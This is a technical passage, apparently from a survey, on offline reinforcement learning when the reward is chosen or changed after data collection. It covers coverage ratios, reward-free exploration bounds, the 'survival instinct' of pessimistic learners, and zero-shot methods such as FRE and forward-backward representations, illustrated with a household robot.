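Value-based learning can combine steps from different trajectories, so a designer who changes the reward needs a log that contains the right individual steps, but no single recorded trajectory has to score well on the new reward.

In the simplest version, software counts how often each action led to each next state:

P̂(s′|s,a) = (times that action a in state s led to s′) / (times that the log contains action a in state s).

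It then solves the Bellman equation backwards from the end of an episode, using these fractions and whatever reward function the designer supplies. The counts don't depend on the reward, so changing the reward means repeating only the second calculation. But any errors in the fractions carry over into the result. If the robot climbed the attic stairs twice in the log and slipped once, the estimated chance of slipping is 50%, and that estimate affects the results for every reward involving the attic.

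### The coverage ratio

How many recordings of the stairs are enough depends on how often the new policy would use them. Let d_h(s,a) be the probability that a policy is in state s and takes action a at step h of an episode. The coverage ratio of a policy π is

C(π) = the largest value of d_h(s,a) under π / d_h(s,a) under β,

over all steps, states and actions, where β is the behavior policy. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, call this quantity state-action concentrability.

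Suppose that the best policy for a new reward would spend 20% of its time on the attic stairs, which make up 0.1% of the log. Ignoring the step number, the ratio is 0.2/0.001 = 200. Recording 1,000 moves on the stairs would take 5,000 steps under that policy, but it takes a million under the behavior policy. In the worst case, the data that any algorithm needs grow in proportion to C(π\*)/ε², where π\* is the best policy for the reward and ε is the shortfall in return that the designer accepts, so halving the accepted shortfall quadruples the data needed.

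If the best policy relies on a step that never occurs in the log, the ratio is infinite. Steier (2026) points out in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that no amount of such data allows reliable improvement without further assumptions.

The ratio can be small even when no recorded trajectory resembles the desired one. In a 20-step task, the robot might have two actions at each step, with its choice having no effect on the next state. If the behavior policy picks actions at random, every action has a ratio of at most 2, but any particular sequence of 20 actions occurs in only about one episode in a million.

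### One reward or every reward

A new reward usually has a different best policy, and the ratio has to be worked out again. Here are some invented figures for the household robot:

| Step | Share of the log | Share under "charge quickly" | Share under "check the attic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor to kitchen | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Kitchen to living room | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Attic stairs | 0.1% | 0% | 20% |
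| Largest ratio | – | 1.5 | 200 |

The log is excellent for a reward based on charging but poor for one based on checking the attic. To work for every possible reward, it would need a small ratio for every policy, because almost any policy could be the best one for some reward.

Some algorithms need this broad coverage even for a single reward, because they may overestimate the value of steps that are rare in the log. A common remedy is pessimism. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, use the estimate

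Q̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P̂(s′|s,a) · V̂(s′) − b(s,a), or 0 if this is negative,

where the sum runs over next states and the penalty b is larger for steps that the log contains less often. With pessimism, it is enough for the log to cover the best policy for the reward in use. That protects the designer from bad surprises, but it doesn't make up for missing data. If the new reward is all about the attic, a pessimistic robot may still stay downstairs.

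There is also a limit to how good any log can be. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines coverability as the smallest worst-case ratio that any distribution of data could achieve. With S states and A actions, coverability is at most S·A, because a perfectly even log would give each state-action pair a share of 1/(S·A). For ten rooms and four actions, it is at most 40.

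### Exploring before there is a reward

Jin and colleagues developed reward-free exploration, a two-phase scheme for deliberately recording a log with good coverage. In the first phase, the agent acts in the environment and records states and actions, but no rewards. In the second, it receives a reward function and must compute a nearly optimal policy from the log, without collecting more data.

The collection algorithm works as follows:

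1. Pick a state s and a step h, and invent a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 for everything else.
2. Run a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on this reward, and keep all the policies it produces along the way.
3. Change these policies so that they act at random once they are in s at step h.
4. Do the same for every other state and step, and pool the policies.
5. Record the log, drawing a policy from the pool at random for each episode.

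Here the algorithm uses many rewards of its own, not the designer's. Each one trains the robot to reach a particular place at a particular time.

The resulting log has a coverage ratio of at most 2SAH, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The bound comes roughly from multiplying three factors. A random draw from the pool picks the policies for a given state and step with probability 1/(SH). These policies reach the state at least half as often as the best possible policy would, and then choose any given action with probability 1/A. The product is 1/(2SAH), the reciprocal of the bound. For ten rooms, four actions and 20 steps, the bound is 1,600, which is much worse than a ratio of 1.5 but applies to every policy at once.

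The bound leaves out states that no policy can reach with probability above a small threshold δ, because no algorithm could record them often and they have little effect on expected reward. With δ = ε/(2SH²), the chance of entering any of these states in an episode is at most SHδ, and entering them loses at most H points of reward, so together they reduce expected reward by at most ε/2.

### The price of not knowing the reward

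Once the log is large enough, the guarantee holds for any number of rewards, including ones the designer chooses after seeing how earlier policies behaved. The only conditions are that each reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the state, the action and the step number.

Jin and colleagues proved that about S²AH⁵/ε² episodes are enough to prepare for every reward and that at least about S²AH²/ε² are necessary. Ridel and Cohen have since settled the dependence on H for environments whose behavior can change from step to step, by proving that at least about S²AH³/ε² episodes are necessary. An algorithm from 2021 already achieved that number up to logarithmic factors. One reward known in advance requires about SAH³/ε² episodes, so preparing for every reward takes S times as many. With ten rooms (S), four actions (A), 20 steps (H) and an accepted shortfall of 0.2 points (ε), the formulas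 give 8 million episodes for one known reward and 80 million for every reward. The formulas leave out constants and describe worst cases, so the factor of ten is more informative than the totals.

The extra factor of S arises because we have more to estimate when the reward is chosen later. Suppose an action takes the robot to one of 100 places at random. If we already know the reward, we only need to estimate one number, the average value of the place where the robot ends up. If the reward is chosen later, it could be high in any subset of the places, so we need to estimate all 100 probabilities. The lower bound of Jin and colleagues uses an environment with many copies of this situation.

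A designer who can narrow down the reward in advance may avoid that factor. When the reward comes from a limited class, whose size is at most a polynomial in S, A and H, Ridel and Cohen's algorithm needs about

SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε

episodes. It explores in a single run, with a bonus that shrinks each time the robot repeats a step, instead of training separately for each state. The first term is the same as for one known reward. But it is the larger of the two only if ε is below 1/(SH), or 0.005 points in the ten-room house. At a shortfall of 0.2, the second term is 40 times the first, and the bound gives no saving over preparing for every reward. Ridel and Cohen acknowledge that a gap remains when the designer doesn't need high accuracy.

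### When the log already exists

Often the designer can't explore any further and has to use an old log. Yin and Wang (2021) analyze this case in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that every state the robot could reach appears in the log, and they write d_m for the share of the log taken up by the rarest recorded combination of state and action. If a policy takes only recorded actions, the ratio between the share of time it spends on a combination and that combination's share of the log can't exceed about 1/d_m, because the policy's share is at most 1.

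For K rewards, the number of episodes needed grows with

H² · (ι + log K) / (d_m ε²), where ι = log(HSA/δ),

and δ is now the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. For all possible rewards it grows with H²Sι/(d_m ε²). In the ten-room house, with δ = 0.05, we get:

| Rewards to prepare for | Data needed, compared with one reward |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7 times |
| 10,000 | 2 times |
| Every possible reward | 10 times |

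The formula for K rewards assumes that nobody used the log to choose them, but in hindsight relabeling the designer often looks at the recordings first. The designer can still use the bound that needs less data by listing the candidate rewards before looking and setting K to the number on the list. For example, a reward with four weights and ten possible values for each gives 10,000 candidates. The designer can choose any of them after watching the recordings, and needs only about twice as much data as for a single reward fixed in advance.

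### Larger and less orderly environments

These results assume few enough states that each one occurs many times in the log. A robot with a camera hardly ever sees the same image twice, so guarantees for it must carry over from one state to similar ones.

Such guarantees exist for environments with a simple structure. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, study linear environments, in which the transition probabilities and rewards are weighted sums of d known features of the state and action. Their algorithm prepares for any number of later rewards in about d²H⁵/ε² episodes. Even with a single known reward, the worst case takes at least about d²H²/ε². Apart from the powers of H, then, not knowing the reward costs nothing extra in these environments. (This is partly because a known reward is less help here. In the worst case, the agent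 has to explore everything anyway.)

Every later reward must be a weighted sum of the same features. If the features describe only speed and position, the designer can't later reward the robot for being quiet. So the designer has to decide part of what the reward can depend on before the robot explores.

Xie and colleagues consider environments where the agent sees complicated images but only a few underlying states determine what happens, as in many video games. The best achievable coverage ratio then depends on the number of underlying states, not the number of images. Standard value-based methods require completeness as well as good coverage. Completeness means that the network can represent the result of putting any of its possible value estimates into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The reward is part of that equation, so a network that meets the condition for one reward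 may not meet it for another.

Steier warns that applying the linear results to the features of an arbitrary deep network can give false confidence. One test is to fit value estimates on part of the data and check how well they satisfy the Bellman equation on the rest. If the errors grow with the length of the episode, the features are inadequate.

For most real robots, the evidence about whether a log can support a reward chosen later comes from experiments. Yarats and colleagues trained a simulated walker to stand, walk and run using data collected without a task reward. That result is encouraging, but nobody can calculate in advance whether a fourth reward would work as well.

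### Scores for whole episodes

Value-based learning needs a reward for every step, while a person who rates old recordings may give only one score per episode. Jia and colleagues show that this is less of an obstacle than it seems. They look for the step reward r̂ whose sums come closest to the recorded totals:

minimize over r̂ the sum over all trajectories of (Σ r̂(s_h,a_h) − R)²,

where R is the total for the trajectory and the inner sum runs over its steps. They fit r̂ on half of the log, use it to label each step in the other half, and run an ordinary offline method on the result.

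The household robot's drives show that totals can be enough. The drive that passed the chair on the left and reached the charger had a return of −9. The one that passed on the right and ended in the bedroom had −23. From these two totals alone, we can't work out what passing on the right and then going to the charger would earn. We can if the log also has a third drive, which passes on the left and ends in the bedroom, with a return of −28. The missing total is then −9 − 23 + 28 = −4, which is correct. We don't need to know how the points divide between the individual moves.

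Jia and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the error in a policy's estimated return is at most about H^(3/2) · √(C(π)/n) for n trajectories. Here C(π) is the ratio for single steps, which was 2 in the task with 20 random choices. Earlier analyses often used the ratio for entire trajectories, which would be about a million for the same task.

The proof assumes that the behavior policy chooses each action from the current state alone, so that different beginnings and endings occur together. Real logs often break this condition. If one operator always passes on the left and charges, and another always passes on the right and ends in the bedroom, the log will never contain the third drive, no matter how many drives they record.

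Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate how much more data is needed when the log records only each episode's total reward. For episodes of H steps, their method needs about H⁴C(π\*)/ε² trajectories, and they prove that no method can improve on the fourth power of H. With a reward for every step, the best known lower bound grows with H³, so having only totals multiplies the data needed by about H, or 20 times for 20-step episodes. The extra factor appears even in a deterministic environment with a coverage ratio of at most 2, so poor coverage doesn't explain it. Comparisons, in which a person says which of two episodes was better, work nearly as well in theory, but the constants can be large when returns vary widely.

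All of this assumes that the score is a sum. Ren and Xie also consider a score of 1 if every step succeeded and 0 otherwise, as when a person marks an entire assembly job as pass or fail. Suppose an episode has 20 steps, each with one right action out of two, and the behavior policy picks at random. Only about one episode in a million gets a 1, and you can't tell from a 0 which step went wrong. Ren and Xie prove that learning from such scores can take on the order of 2^H episodes. By their bound, even 100,000 episodes can't guarantee an average success rate above about 80%, although a perfect policy exists. If someone marked each step as right or wrong, a few dozen episodes would probably be enough, because about half of them would contain the right action at any given step.

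### What to collect in advance

A designer who expects to change the reward should first list as many plausible future rewards as possible and make sure that the sensors record everything these rewards refer to. For each reward, they can sketch what a good policy would do and check how often those steps occur in the log. If a robot's log rarely includes the attic, a few deliberate trips there may be more useful than another thousand drives to the charger. Operators should also vary what they do after reaching a given place, so that the log contains different combinations of beginnings and endings. People who rate episodes as passed or failed should mark where each failure happened.

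Steier recommends that, after the reward changes, the designer estimate how well the log covers the new policy before using that policy. If coverage is poor, the designer can still estimate a range for the policy's performance, but should wait for more data before deploying it.

The main drawback of broad exploration is the time it takes. Much of that time will go to recording behavior that no later reward needs, although designers who try many rewards can reuse the same log for all of them. With a physical machine, broad exploration can also be dangerous. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues deliberately tries every action in every place the robot can reach, including driving forward at the top of the stairs. The bounds count only episodes, so they don't account for broken robots or injured people.

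Designers can reduce the danger by ruling out actions that aren't needed under any acceptable reward. This does little harm if the learner is pessimistic, since it will avoid actions the log doesn't contain. But if they keep the robot off the stairs and someone later wants it to carry laundry to the attic, they will have to record new drives and take the risk then.

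## Logs on which changing the labels hardly changes the behavior

Pessimistic learners avoid actions that are rare in the log. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that this can make the reward almost irrelevant. On some widely used logs, policies trained on the opposite of the true reward did about as well as policies trained on the true reward.

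The team tried three wrong rewards: zero on every step, a random number between 0 and 1 on every step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. They trained about 16,000 policies, mostly on 15 logs of simulated locomotion from the benchmark D4RL and on 15 robot-arm tasks from the benchmark Meta-World. They used five algorithms: IQL, CQL, the Decision Transformer, and two value-based methods with provable pessimism, ATAC and PSPI.

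### Scores with the wrong reward

The table gives ATAC's scores on some of the D4RL logs, on a scale where 0 is roughly the score of random actions and 100 that of an expert. "Medium" logs come from one mediocre policy, and "medium-replay" logs from many policies.

| Log | Copying the log | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random actions | 3.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
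| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker, medium | 68.1 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker, expert | 108.3 | 110.3 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 19.3 | 80.2 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Two-legged runner, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Two-legged runner, medium and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

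When training on wrong rewards, the team removed the moments when the hopper or walker falls from the logs. They used the same shortened logs for the true-reward column, so only the reward differs.

On the medium hopper log, policies trained on each of the wrong rewards did slightly better than the one trained on the true reward, and far better than copying. The reversed reward penalizes the hopper for staying upright and for moving forward, but the policy trained on it stayed upright for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the log.

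The score in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because the hopper earns a point for each step it stays upright. Standing still for a whole episode would score about 31, and the policy trained on the reversed reward seems to have learned little more than to stand still. Even that is remarkable, since the hopper in the log falls after 22 steps on average.

These results also benefited from tuning that a designer with only a wrong reward couldn't do. For the four value-based methods, the team tuned the settings that control pessimism separately for each log and each reward, and picked those with the best true scores.

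### A grid with lava and a key

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small grid world. The agent has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. The true reward is +1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other move, and there is no penalty for staying at the key. The log contains 500 episodes. In 100 of them, the agent takes the best route to the key and stays there for the remaining steps. In the other 400, it touches the lava and the recording stops.

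A policy that copied the most common action in each state walked into the lava and scored −1.19. PEVI, a pessimistic value-based method, scored 0.92, the highest possible return, with the true reward and with each of the three wrong ones.

PEVI works backwards from the last step. If the log contains an action in a given state at a given step, PEVI values the action at its logged reward plus the value of the next state, minus a small penalty for rarity. Otherwise, PEVI gives the action a very low value, the floor. Every recording stops when the agent touches lava, so the log contains no actions from that point on and the floor applies. Recordings in which the agent reaches the key continue to the last step, so the floor never applies to them.

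Suppose the floor is −20 and the route into the lava takes five moves. Leaving out the small penalties, the two routes have these values:

| Reward in the log | Route to the key | Route into the lava, recorded rewards only | Route into the lava, with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.92 | −1.04 | −21.04 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Random, on average | 10 | 2.5 | −17.5 |
| Reversed | −0.92 | 1.04 | −18.96 |

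With the reversed reward, the recorded returns are almost 2 points higher for the lava, but the floor outweighs this difference. Copying fails because every move toward the lava is common in the log, and a copying policy picks each move without accounting for what comes next.

The "survival instinct" in the paper's title is this tendency to choose actions that let the agent stay within the recorded data. It is a by-product of the arithmetic and doesn't require a reward for surviving.

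### Positive data bias

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem:

maximize the expected return under the logged reward, subject to never leaving the states and actions in the log.

The reward therefore only affects which policy is learned from among those that keep to the behavior recorded in the log. If all of those policies are good, it hardly matters which one is learned.

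A log has a positive data bias for a set of possible rewards if, for every reward in the set, the policies that are best under it among those that stay inside the log also earn close to the best possible true return. If they always come within ε of that return, the bias has size 1/ε. A pessimistic learner is guaranteed to do well if the log covers what the best policy does and either the reward is correct or the log has a large positive bias. This guarantee doesn't account for the difficulty of finding a policy that stays inside the log.

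Such a bias can arise unintentionally. If the best policy made the recordings, an agent that stays close to the recorded behavior will act like that policy. If people stop a recording whenever something goes wrong, the longest episodes tend to be the best ones, as in the grid world. Li and colleagues call this a length bias and expect it in fields such as robotics and healthcare, where someone usually intervenes before a serious failure.

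To measure the bias of an actual log, they train on the three wrong rewards and compute

estimated bias = J\* / max(J\* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_reversed), 0),

where each J is a return under the true reward and J\* is an estimate of the best possible one. If we use the scores in the first table and set J\* to 100, the medium hopper log gets 100/8.5, or about 12. The runner log that mixes medium and expert data gets 100/59, or 1.7. The expert walker log gets infinity because even its worst policy scored above 100. The estimate depends on the algorithm, and computing it requires the true reward and a way to test the policies. A designer who is still unsure what to reward can't calculate it.

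### Logs on which the reward mattered

The last four rows of the first table show the limits of the effect. The medium-replay logs contain many ways to keep going, some much better than others, so avoiding unrecorded actions isn't enough to find a good policy. On the hopper's medium-replay log, reversing the reward cut ATAC's score from 99.4 to 48.1. That is still well above the score from copying, so pessimism helped but didn't make up for the loss of the correct reward.

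The two-legged runner's episodes all last 1,000 steps, however badly it runs, so its logs have no length bias. With wrong rewards, most algorithms did at best about as well as copying. Changing the reward changed the behavior most clearly on the mixed log. That log contains both mediocre and expert running, and a policy can stay inside it by doing either. ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward and 41.0, about the mediocre policy's score, with the reversed one. IQL's score fell from 94.8 to 37.9.

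Li and colleagues conclude that diverse data can even hurt when a good reward isn't available. Yarats and colleagues, by contrast, followed the usual advice to explore as widely as possible when they collected data for rewards chosen later. The two positions are compatible because the reward has more effect on behavior when the data are varied, which helps if the reward is right and does damage if it is wrong.

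Some of the apparent failures have another cause. On the medium walker log, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero reward, but it scored only 2.1 with the true reward and the falls removed. Removing the falls was enough to break CQL, perhaps by making its training unstable, so the drop from 81.4 to 2.0 is almost no evidence of how the reward affects CQL.

The robot-arm results were also mixed. For each Meta-World task, the team recorded 10 attempts by a hand-written program and 100 with noise added to its actions. On inserting a peg, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 92% with the reversed one, while copying succeeded 58% of the time. On opening a drawer, ATAC succeeded 72% of the time with the true reward but only 35% with zero reward, while copying succeeded 88% of the time.

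The zero-reward logs still contained information about these tasks. The team ended each successful attempt at the goal and marked it as finished, which a learner treats as staying at the goal forever. Failed attempts timed out after 500 steps. In the original version of Meta-World, every attempt lasts 500 steps, and such data generally have no positive bias. A designer who replaces the rewards in a log but keeps the old end markers therefore keeps part of the old goal.

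### Why the Decision Transformer hardly reacted

The Decision Transformer's scores changed even less on several logs:

| Log | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 62.4 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 62.6 |
| Two-legged runner, medium and expert | 78.8 | 81.1 | 79.6 | 78.3 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 84.0 | 60.7 | 67.8 | 68.8 |

Pessimism can't explain why changing the labels hardly changes the Decision Transformer's behavior, because the model doesn't estimate values or penalize rare actions. The team requested a return from the top 10% under whichever reward the model was trained on.

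With zero rewards, every trajectory has the same return, so by the formula for imitation the label has no effect and the policy copies the log. Random rewards add up to about half a point per step, so a high return means a long episode. Asking for a high return therefore helps the hopper but not the runner, because the runner's episodes are all the same length.

Reversing the rewards is the best test of whether the labels affect behavior. On the runner's mixed log, requesting a high reversed return means requesting the slowest running recorded. A policy that followed this request should score about 40, but the Decision Transformer scored 78.3. It apparently ignored the requested return, a weakness that other studies have found by different methods. It did use the label to some extent on the hopper's medium-replay log, where the true reward gave the best score.

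With all rewards set to zero, the Decision Transformer scored 60.7 on that log, against 26.7 for plain copying. Ignoring the label doesn't explain this gap. One possible reason is that the Decision Transformer also reads the last 20 steps and the step number. Recordings that are still running late in an episode come mostly from better policies, so the step number may provide some of the same information as a length bias.

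### Labeling unlabeled recordings with zero

A designer may have correct rewards for a small part of a log and none for the rest. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested a simple solution, giving every unlabeled step the lowest possible reward, scaled to zero. Some correct labels remain, unlike in the survival experiments.

They tried this on the hopper with 10,000 labeled steps and about a million unlabeled ones:

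| Labeled data | Unlabeled data | Labeled data only | Unlabeled steps set to zero | Unlabeled steps given true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 112.3 |
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 69.8 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |

Giving unlabeled steps a reward of zero works best when the labeled steps are a random sample of the whole log. If 1% of the steps have labels, the zeros shrink the average reward of every action to about 1% of its true value, which leaves the order of the actions unchanged. The method can also work when the labeled data are excellent and the unlabeled data are poor, because a low reward for poor behavior is nearly correct. When the unlabeled data are better than the labeled data, a cautious learner benefits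 from staying close to the unlabeled data, even though their rewards are wrong.

In the last row, the labeled data were mediocre, the unlabeled data were worse, and the false zeros outweighed the benefit of having more data. Keeping only unlabeled steps with high estimated values raised the score from 9.9 to 33.2. The third row looks similar, but the wrong labels weren't the problem, since the true rewards did no better than zeros.

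In a maze with a four-legged robot, filling in the missing rewards with zeros raised the score from 17.2 to 82.7, almost the same as with true rewards. Training a network to predict the missing rewards gave a score of 0. Yu and colleagues suggest that a policy learns to reach situations where the network's predictions are too high, and that zeros avoid this problem because they are never too high. The zeros were often wrong, though. In a diagnostic check of Yu and colleagues' multi-task data, about 60% of the unlabeled data had succeeded at the task.

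### How later studies responded

Later studies have mostly accepted the survival result and changed their tests because of it. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) study how to learn rewards from human comparisons. They point out that D4RL can't show whether a learned reward is good if a completely wrong one does well, so they built new datasets on which the reward matters.

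*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also chose datasets on which a method can't learn the task from incorrect rewards. On one Meta-World button-pressing task, training with the true reward succeeded 56% of the time, while a standard method that learned its reward from 500 comparisons succeeded only 0.3% of the time. Meta-World data recorded differently can therefore be very sensitive to the reward.

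*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports two reference scores for every task, one with true rewards and one with all rewards set to zero. If the two scores are close, the task can't show whether a learned reward is good. The paper notes that the reward has little effect on offline algorithms when the logs contain only expert demonstrations.

*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a study of job scheduling, comes closest to challenging the finding that broad data need a good reward, because it argues for broad data. A pessimistic learner undervalues useful actions missing from a narrow log, and the study found an advantage in learning from random schedules. But that advantage shrank or reversed when the trajectories were incomplete or the reward didn't match the objective, which is consistent with the finding.

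### Protection from a wrong label, resistance to a new one

If the reversed reward in the grid world is a mistake, the agent does well to fetch the key anyway. But if the designer has changed their mind and now wants the agent to avoid the key, the new label has failed, because the training data is identical and the agent still fetches the key.

The protection is useful when a log contains only acceptable behavior. Li and colleagues deleted every step with a safety cost from 16 logs of simulated robots and ran ordinary algorithms on the rest. One of these, ATAC, stayed within the cost limit on 9 of the 16 tasks, while the best specialized safety method for each task did so on 7. But ATAC's cost was several times the limit on the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, so deleting unsafe steps doesn't guarantee safety.

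The same mechanism can preserve behavior that nobody wants any more. Suppose every complete drive in the household robot's log passes the chair on the left, where a baby now plays. The designer adds a penalty of 50 points for passing on the left and retrains. If the learner values unrecorded actions at −200, the robot will still pass on the left. Li and colleagues warn that social biases in a log, such as racial or gender bias, can likewise be hard to correct by relabeling the log with a new reward.

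A designer can check for this by training on the same log with the new reward, with zeros, and with the new reward reversed. If all three policies behave alike, the new label has little effect, even if the behavior is good. Making the learner less pessimistic would give the reward more influence, but it would also let the robot act on value estimates that no recording supports. It would be safer to move the baby, record some drives that pass on the right, and train again.

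## Choosing the reward after training has finished

Recording new drives and training again takes time. Some methods avoid this by training a policy once, on a log without rewards, and accepting a reward function only when someone uses the policy. The user then chooses the reward function itself, rather than only a value on a scale that the designer has already fixed.

Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, define a zero-shot agent as one that can solve any task in its environment "instantly with no additional planning or learning", after a training phase without rewards. Ideally, it performs almost as well as an ordinary offline method trained on the same log with the right rewards. The user can supply the reward as a formula or as a set of states with scores. Only the first is strictly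 zero-shot, because the second requires labeled examples. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this need for labeled examples makes the name misleading. Zero-shot generalization usually means doing well on a new task at the first attempt, with no earlier data from it.

In principle, a designer could list every possible reward up to some precision and train a policy for each. Practical methods instead train one policy π(a|s,z), along with a way to turn any reward into z.

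### Training on random rewards

Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, extend hindsight relabeling in the most direct way. They relabel the log with a huge number of invented reward functions. Their method, FRE, works as follows:

1. Invent a reward function at random and compute it on 32 states from the log.
2. Give the 32 pairs of states and rewards to an encoder, a network that turns them into a list of numbers z.
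3. Give z to a second network, the decoder, along with other states from the log. Train both networks so that the decoder predicts the rewards of those states.
4. When the predictions stop improving, freeze the encoder. Then train the policy by value-based learning. For each batch, invent a reward function, encode it as z, and relabel the recorded steps with it.
5. In use, have the user score 32 states. The frozen encoder turns the scores into z, and the policy acts on it.

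The training objective for the first stage is

maximize Σ log q(r(s)|s,z) − β · KL(p(z|pairs) ‖ N),

where p is the encoder, q is the decoder and the sum runs over the decoder's states. The second term penalizes the encoder for putting more information into z than it needs. It measures how far the distribution of z is from a standard bell curve N. Freezing the encoder keeps the meaning of z from changing while the policy learns, which the team found important for estimating values correctly.

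A third of the invented rewards are for reaching a random state from the log, a third are random weighted sums of the state variables, and a third are small neural networks with random weights.

To see what the encoder does, imagine a robot in a straight corridor with positions x from −1 to 1. Suppose that every invented reward has the form r = w·x, with a random slope w. The encoder can then describe any of them with one number, the slope, which it can calculate as

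z = Σ x·r / Σ x².

A user who wants the robot at the right-hand end scores two positions, giving 1 to x = 0.5 and −1 to x = −0.5. The encoder outputs z = (0.5 + 0.5)/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2. The decoder predicts a reward of 2 at the right-hand end, which the user never scored. Training included many positive slopes, so the policy drives the robot right.

Now suppose the user wants the robot to stop in the middle, and scores x = −0.5, 0 and 0.5 with 0, 1 and 0. The formula gives z = 0, which stands for a reward of 0 everywhere, so the request is lost. If the invented rewards had included goals, the encoder would have learned to put their positions into z. (The real encoder outputs many numbers, which a person can't read off like this.)

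The choice of states to score matters too. If the robot is at the charger in 1% of the log and the user scores 32 states drawn at random, there is a 72% chance that none of them shows the robot there. The scores would then be the same whether the user was rewarding time at the charger or nothing at all.

### Adding up features

An older approach, successor features, starts with a list of d features φ(s) that describe each state, and assumes that every later reward is a weighted sum of them, r(s) = φ(s)ᵀz. (The notation φᵀz means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results.) Training learns the expected discounted sum of each feature,

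ψ(s,a,z) = the expected value of φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …,

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow when the robot takes action a in state s and then acts by the policy for z. The value of an action is then ψ(s,a,z)ᵀz, and the policy picks the action for which this is highest.

For the household robot, three features are enough to describe the original reward: a move, a bump and a flat battery. Each plan from the corridor has a total for each feature, here without discounting:

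| Plan from the corridor | Moves | Bumps | Flat batteries | Value, bump costs 5 | Value, bump costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the chair, then the charger | 3 | 1 | 0 | −8 | −53 |
| Right of the chair, then the charger | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Right of the chair, then the bedroom | 2 | 0 | 1 | −22 | −22 |

The first three numbers in each row don't depend on the reward. Changing the penalty for a bump changes only the weights, so the software can recompute the values without training.

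If the user supplies scores and not weights, the software finds the weights by linear regression:

z = the weights that minimize the average of (r(s) − φ(s)ᵀz)² over the scored states.

If an ordinary move scores −1, a move with a bump scores −6 and a move on which the battery dies scores −21, the weights are −1, −5 and −20. Touati and colleagues restate a theorem that the resulting policy is optimal for every reward that is a weighted sum of the features, provided that ψ is learned perfectly during training.

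The difficulty is choosing the features. In a maze, a robot's coordinates describe its position completely, but Touati and colleagues found that successor features built on them couldn't solve goal-reaching tasks. A reward that is a weighted sum of coordinates always increases in some direction, so it can't single out a point in the middle. On a circular track with n places, however, two features, the sine and cosine of the robot's angle, are enough to reach any of them.

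### Averaging labeled states

Forward-backward representations (FB) learn the features and their sums together. They start from the successor measure M(s,a,s′), which is the expected number of visits the robot makes to state s′ after taking action a in state s, with later visits discounted. For any reward r, the value of taking action a in state s is the sum of M(s,a,s′)·r(s′) over all states s′.

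A table of M for every pair of states would be enormous, so FB approximates it with two networks that each output d numbers:

M(s,a,s′) ≈ F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s′) · ρ(s′),

where ρ(s′) is the share of the log taken up by s′. The forward network F describes where an action leads under the policy for z, and the backward network B describes a state as a destination. Putting the approximation into the sum for the value gives

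value of a in s ≈ F(s,a,z)ᵀz_r, where z_r = the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the log.

All the information about the reward is in z_r. To use a new reward, the software scores a sample of states from the log, multiplies each state's B by its score, and averages the results to get z_r. It then sets z to z_r, and the policy picks the action with the highest F(s,a,z)ᵀz. To reach a single goal state, the software can set z to that state's B.

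In a made-up example, d = 2 and the log is divided equally among four rooms. B is (1, 0) for the hall, (−1, 0) for the bedroom, and (0, 1) for both the kitchen and the living room.

| Reward | z |
|---|---|
| 1 in the hall | (0.25, 0) |
| 1 in the hall, −1 in the bedroom | (0.5, 0) |
| 1 in the kitchen | (0, 0.25) |
| 1 in the living room | (0, 0.25) |
| 1 in the hall and in the kitchen | (0.25, 0.25) |

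The input for a sum of rewards is the sum of their inputs, which makes requests easy to combine. But two numbers are too few to distinguish all four rooms, so the policy gets the same input for the kitchen as for the living room. The first two rows are also equivalent requests, because doubling z doubles every value and leaves the best action unchanged.

### What each method fixes in training

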